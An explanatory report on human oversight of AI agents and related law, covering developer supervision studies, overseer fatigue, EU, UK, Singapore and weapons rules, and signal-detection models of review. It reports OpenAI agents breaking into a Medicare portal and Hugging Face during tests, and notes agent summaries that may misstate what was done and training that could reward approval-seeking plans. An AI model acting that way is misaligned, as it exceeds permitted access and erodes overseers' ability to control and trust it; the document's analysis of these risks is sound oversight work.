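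Developers did much of their supervising before the agent wrote any code. Some kept a list of things the agent must never delete, while others used the default settings. Developers drafted plans with the agent, corrected them and divided large tasks into pieces small enough to test separately. One developer wrote the central part of the code without the agent because its plan repeatedly failed to address the main problem.

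*The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) starts from Sheridan's model and studies how experienced developers supervise coding agents. The developers rarely watched an agent work. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the tasks were small and finished quickly. Developers noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. In Sheridan's terms, they put more effort into planning and teaching than into monitoring.

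Most of the discussion concerned review afterwards, which was harder than it sounds. Developers understood code less well when they had not written it. If they asked the agent to fix one fault, they had to review everything again in case it had changed something else. Many relied on shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
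- They skimmed the code, the agent's summary or its stated reasons.
- They trusted the agent when they did not know the subject themselves.

People can check an agent's work using tests, the agent's plans and summaries, or a second agent. Tests are the most useful of these if a person has checked that they cover what matters. Plans and summaries are much weaker evidence because the agent wrote them and may have done something different. One developer felt safer when two agents agreed, but both could make the same mistake.

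The developers also supervised the agent more closely when the stakes were higher. One let the agent "run wild" on prototypes, while another read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system. Skipping review is sensible as long as the code is only used as a prototype. If the retailer turns a demonstration into its live refund software, someone has to do the review that the developer skipped.

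Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as Dhanorkar and colleagues do, and all 17 described their own behaviour. The study identifies kinds of supervision but does not measure how common or effective they are. Because its tasks were small, it may also understate how hard it is to supervise longer runs.

Other developers also seem to want selective involvement. In a survey of 21 experienced users, *Hedwig* (2026) found that 11 preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and two preferred it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. But 13 worried about subtle faults passing review, and 12 worried about losing their understanding of the code. Milestone checks will do little to address the second worry unless developers take the time to understand the code at each one.

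### The argument that oversight weakens the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents wear down the people who are supposed to oversee them:

1. Nobody can test every sequence of actions that a flexible agent might take, and reviewing its outputs misses some errors. People therefore have to supervise it during use.
2. Good supervision requires attention, an understanding of the situation, critical judgement and knowledge of the task.
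3. Current agents produce too much material to follow and ask for repeated approvals. They also take over the work through which people would maintain their knowledge.
4. Using these agents therefore weakens the abilities that supervision needs.

They add that training could make this worse if a developer treats each approval as a sign that the agent did well. Tired users approve plans that are confident and easy to skim, so training may produce more of those plans, which make users less careful still. This can happen without any deception by the agent, as long as its training rewards approval.

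The testers' decline from 17% to 5% supports part of the third step, since repeated requests seem to have made people less careful within a session. The decline does not show lasting damage. The evidence for lasting effects comes mostly from other kinds of automation, and some of it, such as the colonoscopy research, is disputed. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility and do not show that it has happened.

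They want developers of agents to use people's attention sparingly. An agent should ask only about decisions that need human judgement and leave the rest to automated checks. It could complete a sensible unit of work and present all the changes together, so that the reviewer can see how they relate. When the stakes are high, the software should slow the reviewer down. For instance, before she approves a change to the live order database, it might ask what assumption her approval depends on.

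Besides rotating staff and scheduling practice without AI, the deployer can enforce breaks, divide long runs into shifts, and teach staff to notice when their attention is fading. It should avoid rewarding them for the volume of work they approve, and keep the decision away from anyone who benefits from approval. At the retailer, the developer with a Friday deadline for the recall option should not be the only person who decides whether it is ready.

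Someone using a personal agent alone is both the beneficiary and the overseer, so those roles cannot be separated. Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several remedies, though they have not tested the combination on agents. Combining them makes sense because breaks and a second reviewer still help when the first reviewer has stopped concentrating.

Mitchell and colleagues discuss three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they learned to judge search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person must authorise while the agent is still working. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. Agents do differ from search engines in this way, but Anthropic's data show that users change how they supervise agents, so it is too early to rule out useful adaptation.

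Mitchell and colleagues partly accept another objection, that better tools and explanations will solve the problem, and several of their own remedies are tools. But a clearer log does not help a person who is too tired to read it or whose manager rewards her for approving quickly.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody has shown that alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, will remove the need for oversight, and that users' needs can conflict. Training on people's preferences also relies on the judgements of people who may no longer be paying attention. Even a very well-aligned agent might not know whether a user who mentions "old branches" means to include a colleague's.

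Anthropic's experiment suggests a further challenge, which is that if an automated check catches far more dangerous commands than people do, it may be better to relieve people of that task than to help them do it well. Mitchell and colleagues would allow automated checks only for properties that need no judgement. Anthropic's check also involves judging what the user has authorised, and it made most of its mistakes on the 52 real cases there.

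### Fewer approvals or better-placed attention

Reducing the number of approvals can improve control if it leaves people time for the decisions that matter. Suppose the retailer's developer can carefully examine 20 requests a day, and the agent makes 300, one of which would damage live orders. If all the requests look alike, she has about a 7% chance of carefully examining the dangerous one. If the software sends her only the 12 that affect live systems, she can examine them all.

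This depends on the software sorting requests correctly, because a dangerous request that it classifies as routine will go through without human review. She has traded a small chance of catching any dangerous request for a good chance of catching the ones the software flags. That trade is worthwhile for commands whose danger is technical and familiar, but much riskier for actions that nobody can reverse, such as emailing 4,000 customers. The software should always hold those for a person to approve.

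Legal and moral problems are harder to sort. Code that refuses recall claims without a receipt may be unlawful, but a permission request is unlikely to reveal this, because the code deletes nothing and does what the developer asked. The developer, or a colleague who knows the law, is more likely to notice the problem when discussing the plan or reviewing the finished code. Someone who stops approving individual commands has to do at least one of these.

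Anthropic argues that rules requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company benefits from fewer interruptions, but the evidence supports this narrow claim. The evidence for letting agents run unattended is weaker. Programmers can test and reverse most of their agents' work. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that automatic checks would also become the default in most of its Claude apps, where users may not be able to do the same.

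### When people found out

An operator can stop an agent only if she learns in time what it is doing. In two incidents in 2026, OpenAI learned only afterwards that its agents had entered other organisations' systems.

An OpenAI agent gained access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 19 June, according to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI's security staff had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. They emailed the government agency responsible on 10 September, 83 days after the access, and the agency's staff saw the message the next day. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's own systems had not detected the breach.

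OpenAI said it spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts". ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the agent was working on an internal evaluation, so this was a test rather than deployment in the company's sense. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had viewed patient records.

OpenAI agents also attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July. This attack too began as a test. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. By then, the attack was over and a stop button could not have prevented any of it.

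Both tests affected real organisations, and OpenAI's findings came too late to protect them. Reading a log two months later can support an investigation and help prevent a repetition, but it gives no control over the original action.

By contrast, in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, a human maintainer rejected malicious code. Maintainers decide which changes enter a software project and review code before accepting it, so a refusal can still keep malicious code out. However, this case also came from testing, not deployment, and one refusal does not show how often maintainers would reject such code.

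## What the law requires of operators and their organisations

The clerk's power over the refund agent depends largely on choices that the retailer and its supplier make before her shift. Several laws and official guidelines now address these choices. They differ in what a person must be able to do, who must make that possible and what counts as proof, and some of the most detailed do not apply yet.

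### Who the EU AI Act covers, and from when

Most duties in the EU AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, many of which the Act lists by use in Annex III. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* contrasts a chatbot that answers employees' general questions with a system that ranks job applicants. The Act treats the second kind as high-risk. Refunds are not on the list, so these duties probably would not apply to the clerk's agent. But suppose the retailer also buys software that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs, and a recruiter reviews its rankings.

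The supplier is then the "provider" and the retailer is the "deployer". The Act also uses "operator", but for organisations, so the recruiter who works with the rankings is not an operator in the Act's sense. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* points out that the Act's definition of "operator" includes deployers. People who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes are not deployers, so the passenger who left her agents to chase a train refund would have had no duties under these rules, and nobody would have been required to train her.

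The duties were due to start in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but a package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus postponed them. The package took effect on 27 July, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* identifies it as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. According to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*, the requirements now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, and to high-risk AI in products such as machinery, toys and lifts from 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which include both articles on human oversight discussed here.

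### Five abilities

Article 14 is mainly addressed to the provider. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Operational human control is broader because it also covers performance. For example, Article 14 was not written to address a case where the retailer's software recommends people fairly and lawfully, but they perform poorly at warehouse work.

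The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. Either way, the people who oversee the system must have five abilities, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate".

| Ability | What the supplier could provide | What the recruiter would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies | Test results for different groups of applicants | A view of many rankings at once |
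| Stay aware of automation bias | Examples of past rankings that were wrong | Time to check the current ones |
| Interpret the output correctly | A note that a score of 62 is not a 62% chance of doing the job well | Knowledge of the job |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A way to move an applicant up that the software respects | A manager who does not count overrides against her |
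| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | A stop button that also holds unsent rejections | Permission to press it |

The monitoring part of the first ability is easy to underestimate. If a faulty update lowers the score of every applicant over 50 by five points, no single application will look wrong. The recruiter could read each one carefully and still miss the pattern, unless her screen also compares scores across age groups.

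The requirement about automation bias is the weakest of the five. The provider must enable people to remain aware of the bias, but awareness may not change what they do. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had trained in evaluating AI output, and they still scored lower when the advice was flawed. On a literal reading, a provider could satisfy this part of the article with a warning, even if the recruiter stops noticing it within a week.

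Overriding a decision protects the applicant better than reversing it. A recruiter who sees the software's ranking before the rejection goes out can easily override it. If the software has already sent the rejection, she can only reverse it, and by then the applicant may have taken another job. The text allows either, so a deployer that cares about the result should insist that recruiters see rankings before rejections are sent.

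None of the five abilities mentions time, which the NATO team described earlier listed as a separate dimension of control. The general requirement that oversight be *effective* probably implies having enough time for it, but the supplier doesn't decide how many applications the recruiter has to review in an afternoon.

Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose each checker misses 20% of wrong matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% get past both. If the second checker simply agrees with the first, the figure stays at 20%, so the benefit of a second check depends on the checks being separate. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, where a wrong match can do great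 harm, if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

### The deployer's part

Article 26 covers much of what the supplier cannot provide. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", and to take measures to ensure that it uses the system in accordance with the provider's instructions. These duties could address reviewers' lack of time. If the instructions set a limit of 50 rankings per reviewer per day, a retailer that gives its recruiter 300 is breaching them. If the instructions set no limit, the recruiter would have to argue that "support" includes a manageable workload, which seems reasonable but is less certain.

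Proving any of this is harder than writing it down. IAPP finds that organisations tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that it is enough. A chart shows who has the role, but not whether the recruiter understands the scores or whether anyone would let her reject one. Better evidence would include a training record, written authority to override the scores, and a few real cases in which she used that authority without having to ask permission.

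Deployers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and notify providers of risks, according to INNOQ's *Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. The logs can show which rankings the recruiter changed, but they may not show whether she considered the hundreds she left alone or just clicked through them. Deployers must inform workers before using such a system in the workplace. They must also tell people when it plays a part in decisions about them, which at least lets an applicant ask the retailer to look again.

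### A standard still in draft

Suppliers will want something more exact than "effectively overseen". European standards bodies are therefore writing technical standards, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* says will help providers "demonstrate compliance with legal requirements". Once the Commission has published a reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that conforms to it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

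The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. The German standards body, DIN, published it on 7 August 2026 as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as a source of terminology, requirements and guidance, written primarily for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. The standard will probably help the supplier more than the retailer, whose difficulties are with staffing and authority.

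Because the standards are urgent, CEN and CENELEC (2025) also decided that they can skip the final vote on a draft if the public enquiry is positive. They would then address comments from the enquiry only in the next version, so the first edition could still contain a gap in the oversight requirements that somebody points out now. Such a gap matters because providers of most Annex III systems, including hiring software, assess their own compliance without an outside body.

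### When a decision is "solely automated"

The recruiter's role already has legal consequences under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. A refused £30 refund is probably not significant enough to qualify, but an automatic job rejection probably is, since the GDPR's recitals mention online recruitment without human intervention.

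The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, whereas under Article 22 of the GDPR, enough human involvement takes a decision outside the rule. This gives companies a reason to add a person as cheaply as possible. The EU data protection authorities' guidelines on automated decisions, revised in 2018, warn that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A recruiter who confirms 200 rankings without reading them would not be enough, but one who reads the applications and is free to depart from the ranking probably would be, even if she usually agrees with it.

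The EU Court of Justice made the test harder to satisfy in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay a loan. A woman who had been refused a loan asked how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but refused to reveal how it weighted the information, and argued that it only supplied scores while its customers made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

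The Court was worried about a gap in protection. The bank that refuses the loan cannot explain the score because it did not calculate it. If the agency that calculated the score is treated as having made no decision, the applicant has nobody to ask for an explanation. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases, but the Court of Justice did not set a percentage for "strongly".

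If a supplier calculates the rankings for the retailer, the same reasoning could apply to the supplier. The recruiter's signature would not help if a low score had already decided the outcome. It is hard to tell when a ranking has too much influence, because a careful recruiter will often agree with an accurate one. A better sign of her own influence than how often she agrees is whether she has information the software lacks and sometimes decides differently because of it.

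The UK has moved away from the EU's wording. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The Act also lets organisations automate more significant decisions than before, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. Many British employers can therefore now reject applicants without meaningful involvement from a recruiter, but those applicants are then entitled to safeguards, including an explanation that the decision was automated and a chance to have a person reconsider it.

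The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, described what reviewers should do in its guidance on AI and data protection, written under the earlier law. They should weigh and interpret a recommendation, consider other factors, and have the authority to go against it. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its output, the regulator may treat the decisions as solely automated. This sensibly puts the burden of proof on the employer, which, unlike the applicant, can keep a record of the recruiter's reasons.

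The EU rule may also change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package that included the AI Omnibus and amendments to the GDPR. According to White & Case, the GDPR amendments were not yet law when the AI Omnibus took effect.

### Human judgement over weapons

Disagreement in weapons policy is partly about whether people must control a weapon or only exercise judgement over the use of force. The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for UN talks, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term and said no fixed level suits every weapon and situation. It also distinguished this judgement from manual control of the weapon. On this view, commanders exercise judgement when they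 decide where a missile defence system may fire, at what and for how long, even if nobody approves each shot.

The directive sets stricter requirements for the systems and procedures that support that judgement. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface, see the system's status and follow clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The military has to test weapons under realistic conditions, and senior officials must review some of them before development and again before use. Because the department does this testing and review itself, most of the evidence of compliance stays inside it. The Patriot crew that shot down a British jet in 2003 formally had judgement over the use of force, but they had poor information and about a minute to decide. Requirements like these help such a crew only if the tests cover those conditions.

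The UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons systems take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a draft from the expert group CCW GGE on LAWS, refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". ThePrint explains that this phrase is meant to ensure that systems which identify, select and engage targets without human intervention comply with the law of war. The draft would also have states refrain from making or acquiring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully.

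The phrase with "and control" seems to require more than the American one, since a commander can judge an attack wisely but be unable to recall the weapon. But "context-appropriate" is about as flexible as "appropriate". In Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair asks states whether people can exercise this control indirectly, before the system selects a target. If they can, the two phrases may allow much the same weapons.

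States also disagree about whether the phrase creates a new duty. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records that the chair moved it from the part of the draft about existing law to the part about obligations specific to these weapons, which makes it look more like an additional requirement. But according to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate said that references to control and judgement set no new legal standard and do not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of use.

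The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, and a review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that governments agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons, and that experts will recommend whether it should be binding. The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

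The talks work by consensus, which strengthens the position of states that oppose binding rules. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries favour such rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel oppose the proposed approach. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the result a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had supported negotiations at the General Assembly a month earlier. No treaty currently deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so an operator's obligations depend on the general law of war and her own government's policy.

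### Agents in finance

Singapore's financial regulator has published some of the most detailed guidance for a single industry. Its proposed *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025) would apply to all financial institutions and expressly cover AI agents. Boards and senior managers would oversee the risks. Institutions would list their AI systems, rate each one by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it, and apply controls, including human oversight, in proportion.

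MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026. An institution's list of AI systems should include each system's approved uses and the people accountable for it, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*. The risk assessment takes into account how much autonomy the institution has given the system. An institution remains accountable for AI it buys from others, so a bank could not refer a wronged customer to its software supplier.

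According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, MAS's requirements on governance and risk assessment apply from 7 October 2027, and those on controls during the system's life, including human oversight, apply from a year later. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* reports that MAS will consult the industry in 2027 about further guidance on agents. Until then at the earliest, MAS will not specify what a bank employee who supervises an agent should be able to do.

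In July 2026 MAS, with banks and technology companies, published a separate paper, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), which goes further but is not binding. Its premise, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*, is that agents increasingly act "at a speed beyond practical human intervention", so SAFR proposes an automatic check before each action. According to Treblle, a vendor with an interest in the subject, the software then denies the action, escalates it, carries it out automatically or observes it. A bank might let its agent pay a regular supplier £400 automatically but have a £40,000 payment to a new account escalated to an employee for a decision. The software also records each decision for later review.

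Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) stresses that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect. A bank that adopts SAFR may well be safer, but could not cite it to MAS as proof of compliance.

Another Singapore agency, IMDA, which regulates the media and communications industries, is more specific about the people involved. It recommends that organisations define checkpoints at which an agent needs human approval, such as before irreversible actions, and that they regularly audit the human oversight itself. Article 14 does not expressly require such an audit, although it would be a direct way to find out whether people had started approving actions automatically.

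### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), surveyed 41 policies and concluded that they could do harm as well as fail. His argument has four steps:

1. The policies rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes.
2. The available research suggests that people mostly cannot do this reliably.
3. The policies therefore give little protection against a faulty algorithm.
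4. They still make the algorithm easier to defend, because officials and suppliers can point to the person in charge.

Green wants to reverse the burden of proof. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could review both before the agency was allowed to go ahead.

Defenders of the AI Act can answer that it doesn't rely on oversight alone. Article 14 describes oversight as particularly relevant to risks that persist after providers have met the Act's other requirements, which include data quality and accuracy. They can also answer that dropping the duty would leave the hiring software in use with nobody watching it, unless something else stopped the retailer from using it. This second answer doesn't fully address Green's argument, because he proposes to replace the duty with a stricter one.

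His second step is also too general, because Vaccaro and colleagues found that people who are better than the AI at a task improve on its results. But this strengthens the case for his remedy, since nobody can tell whether the recruiter is one of those people without testing her on rankings that contain mistakes. Article 14 requires the supplier to enable her to override the software, but it does not expressly require anyone to show that she overrides the right rankings.

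The objection is weaker where a person is involved for a reason other than accuracy, such as making an exception for the widow with the late kettle. We could not decide whether the clerk should have the power to make exceptions by measuring how many errors she catches.

### Elish's account of misplaced blame

Rules that put a person in charge of an AI system also give others someone to blame when it fails. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes this danger by comparing the operator to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that operators take the moral and legal blame for failures they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

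One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve had stuck open and the reactor was losing cooling water. When a light on the control panel went out, the operators thought the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. They therefore cut back the emergency water supply. This made the accident worse, but the panel's designers had given them a signal that was easy to misread. Elish similarly discusses Air France flight 447 as a case where attention to the pilots' errors can obscure how the automation shaped those errors.

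Operators sometimes fail at things they could have done, and they can deserve some of the blame. In March 2018 an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. She could have watched the road, so she was not merely a scapegoat. But US accident investigators also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about complacency. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against the company, while Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. That outcome supports Elish's concern about how much of the blame operators get.

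Most of the rules above place their duties on organisations. Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's mistake, and under Article 26 the retailer must make sure the recruiter has training and authority. This limits who is liable to the applicant, but it doesn't stop the retailer from dismissing the recruiter. Assigning oversight to particular people makes dismissal easier, because the recruiter's name will be on file after a failure. That file should also record how many rankings she had to review that day, what her screen showed, and whether she could have stopped the rejections without asking anyone.

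## How to tell whether the interplay is adequate

A retailer can follow every rule on human oversight and still employ a clerk who would miss a serious fault in its refund agent. To find out whether the two work well enough together, the retailer has to ask what the clerk needs to prevent harm, and then measure how often she prevents it.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the reduction of risk to be the main purpose of oversight. They propose that a person is effective at it if and only if she meets four conditions:

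- *causal power*: she can make a real difference to the system or its effects;
- *epistemic access*: she knows enough to recognise the risk and what would reduce it;
- *self-control*: she can choose any course of action open to her and carry it out;
- *fitting intentions*: she wants to reduce the risk, while giving suitable weight to other people's interests.

How much the overseer needs of each depends on the job. Someone who works beside a factory robot may need a stop button. Someone who checks an AI tool for assessing university applications may only need to disregard its recommendation and report the problem to the supplier. Sterz and colleagues call a stop button that does not work a "pseudo-option", and it gives the overseer no causal power.

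Suppose an update makes the refund agent pay every customer twice. The clerk sees the duplicates, has a button that holds payments before they leave the account, is alert, and wants to prevent the loss. She presses the button, and the second payments stay in the account.

Duplicate payments can go through if any one condition is missing. If someone has disconnected the button, she can see the duplicates but can't stop them. If the button works but her screen merges the two payments into one line, she has no reason to press it. If she sees the duplicates but panics and freezes, she has the power and the knowledge to stop them but lacks self-control. And if her manager pays her a bonus for every payment that goes out, she may see the duplicates and leave them alone.

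The money leaves in all four versions, so each condition seems necessary. The example of the panicking clerk isolates self-control better than the cases Sterz and colleagues mention, such as a person who is short of sleep or whose mind wanders from dull work, because such a person usually also knows less about the situation.

The conditions are necessary for preventing harm reliably, but not for every good outcome, since a clerk who has noticed nothing could still press the button by accident. One person doesn't have to meet all the conditions. If the clerk can see the duplicates but only her supervisor can stop them, neither is effective alone, so the retailer should assess both people and the phone line between them.

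It is harder to say whether the four conditions are enough. Suppose the clerk meets all of them but halts every refund for four hours to prevent £200 of duplicates. Sterz and colleagues could reply that she lacked epistemic access, which includes knowing which effects of an intervention are most desirable. If she knew that but acted too slowly, they could say she lacked sufficient causal power. Almost any failure fits one of the four conditions, so the claim that they are enough is hard to refute but does not predict much. Sterz and colleagues are deliberately vague about how much effectiveness is enough in a given context. The conditions are therefore useful for finding out what an overseer lacks, but the retailer still needs to measure how well the clerk does.

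Sterz and colleagues also use power, knowledge and self-control as their conditions for moral responsibility. On their account, a clerk with a disconnected button is not responsible for the double payments, even if her job title includes "oversight". The clerk with the bonus is responsible, and so is her manager if he knew what the bonus would do and could have changed it. Sterz and colleagues find little in the EU AI Act that directly corresponds to fitting intentions, so a retailer that checks only its legal duties could easily overlook the bonus.

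### Five questions about a brain scan

Gaube and colleagues divide the overseer's work into monitoring and intervention and give preconditions for each. Monitoring succeeds only if the relevant information is available and the overseer detects and interprets it. Intervention succeeds only if the overseer is capable of acting and a suitable action is feasible.

In one example, radiologists use an AI tool to look for bleeding in the head. The tool highlights suspicious areas, gives a probability and can move urgent scans up the queue.

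| Precondition | What the radiologist needs | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Information is available | The scan, the patient's history and confirmation that the tool has processed the scan | The scan never reached the tool's server, and the missing warning looks like an all-clear |
| She detects it | Enough time, and a display that makes important signs noticeable | After dozens of false alarms, she has stopped looking at the warnings |
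| She interprets it correctly | Knowledge of what the tool confuses with blood | She accepts a harmless calcium deposit as bleeding |
| She is capable of acting | The skill, authority and willingness to overrule the tool | She is new and worries about contradicting it |
| The action is feasible | A step that is available in time and addresses the risk | A second opinion would take an hour, and the patient may need surgery now |

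If each precondition holds in 95% of dangerous cases and the failures are unrelated, all five hold in only about 77% of those cases. The hospital should usually fix the earliest failure first, because more authority will not help a radiologist who doesn't know that the tool never processed the scan.

Some faults are very hard to notice in a single case. An update might make the tool miss more bleeding in patients who have recently had brain surgery, but each radiologist might see only one or two such cases. A senior radiologist reviewing many cases together could notice a cluster of overrides, a change in the number of warnings or slower reporting. Gaube and colleagues describe two possible responses. A committee could limit the tool to certain patients, or the clinical lead could suspend it for the affected diagnoses and inform the supplier.

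But totals can hide a fault too. Suppose 2% of patients with bleeding have had recent surgery, and the update raises the tool's miss rate among them from 10% to 40%. The overall miss rate rises only from 10% to 10.6%, which looks like ordinary variation. The hospital has to examine such groups separately.

### Handover, error detection and synergy

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding ways oversight can reduce harm. In a *handover*, the person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. The radiologist does this if she learns that the server is down and reads the scans unaided. *Error detection* requires her to notice that a working tool has given a wrong answer and to decide whether to overrule it. *Synergy* requires her to overrule wrong answers and rely on right ones well enough that she and the tool do better together than either would alone.

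A hospital could mistake a radiologist's success at catching an AI tool's errors for synergy between the two. Suppose 100 patients have bleeding and the tool finds 90 of them. The radiologist catches six of the ten it missed but dismisses nine of its correct findings, so together they find 87, three fewer than the tool alone. The combined result could still be better for patients if the six bleeds she caught were large and the nine she dismissed were tiny.

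The hospital should not assume that it has achieved synergy, because human-AI combinations have on average done worse than the better of the two alone. But it may not need synergy for every purpose. A radiologist who adds nothing to the tool's accuracy on an ordinary night is still essential when the server fails, provided she can still read a scan without the tool.

### Monitoring as signal detection

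*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to the search for inaccurate and unfair outputs. Psychologists use this theory for tasks where a person must pick out something important from misleading or uncertain evidence. Gaube and colleagues likewise describe an overseer who gathers evidence until she has enough to justify stepping in.

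Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, and its reviewer stops 80% of the bad ones but also 5% of the good ones.

| | If 1% of actions are bad | If 0.1% of actions are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad actions | 100 | 10 |
| Bad actions she stops | 80 | 8 |
| Bad actions that get past her | 20 | 2 |
| Good actions she stops | 495 | about 500 |
| All her stops | 575 | about 508 |
| Share of her stops that are right | 14% | 1.6% |

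An overseer who judges 95% of good actions correctly will still be wrong most of the times she stops the agent, whether 1% or 0.1% of its actions are bad, because good actions far outnumber bad ones. If the agent improves from 1% to 0.1%, her record will look much worse even though her skill has not changed. Her colleagues may start to ignore her, and she may start to doubt herself.

She can alter the balance by requiring more or less evidence before she steps in. In the standard version of the theory, the evidence from good and bad actions forms two overlapping bell curves of equal width. Her ability to tell them apart, written *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations:

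d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-stop rate) = 0.84 − (−1.64) ≈ 2.5

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. With the same ability, she could catch 90% of bad actions while wrongly stopping about 11% of good ones, or catch about 56% while wrongly stopping only 1%. If a manager tells her to be more careful, she may therefore just make fewer mistakes of one kind and more of the other. To reduce both, she needs to get better at telling good actions from bad ones, for example by checking each payment against a separate delivery record.

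### Does review pay for itself?

Whether the retailer should keep a reviewer like this depends partly on what each mistake costs. As an illustration, review pays for itself on an average action if

p·h·L > (1 − p)·f·C + R

On the left, *p* is the share of actions that are bad, *h* is the share of bad actions that the reviewer catches, and *L* is the loss each catch prevents. On the right, *f* is the share of good actions she stops, *C* is the cost of each such stop, and *R* is the cost of reviewing one action.

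Suppose *L* is £1,000, *C* is £20 and *R* is £1. If 1% of actions are bad, review prevents £8 of losses per action and costs about £2, so it is well worth doing. If 0.1% are bad, it prevents only 80p of losses per action for about the same cost. Review breaks even when about one action in 400 is bad.

At 0.1%, better training could not make the review worthwhile, because even a perfect reviewer would avert an average loss of £1 per action, which is what her time costs.

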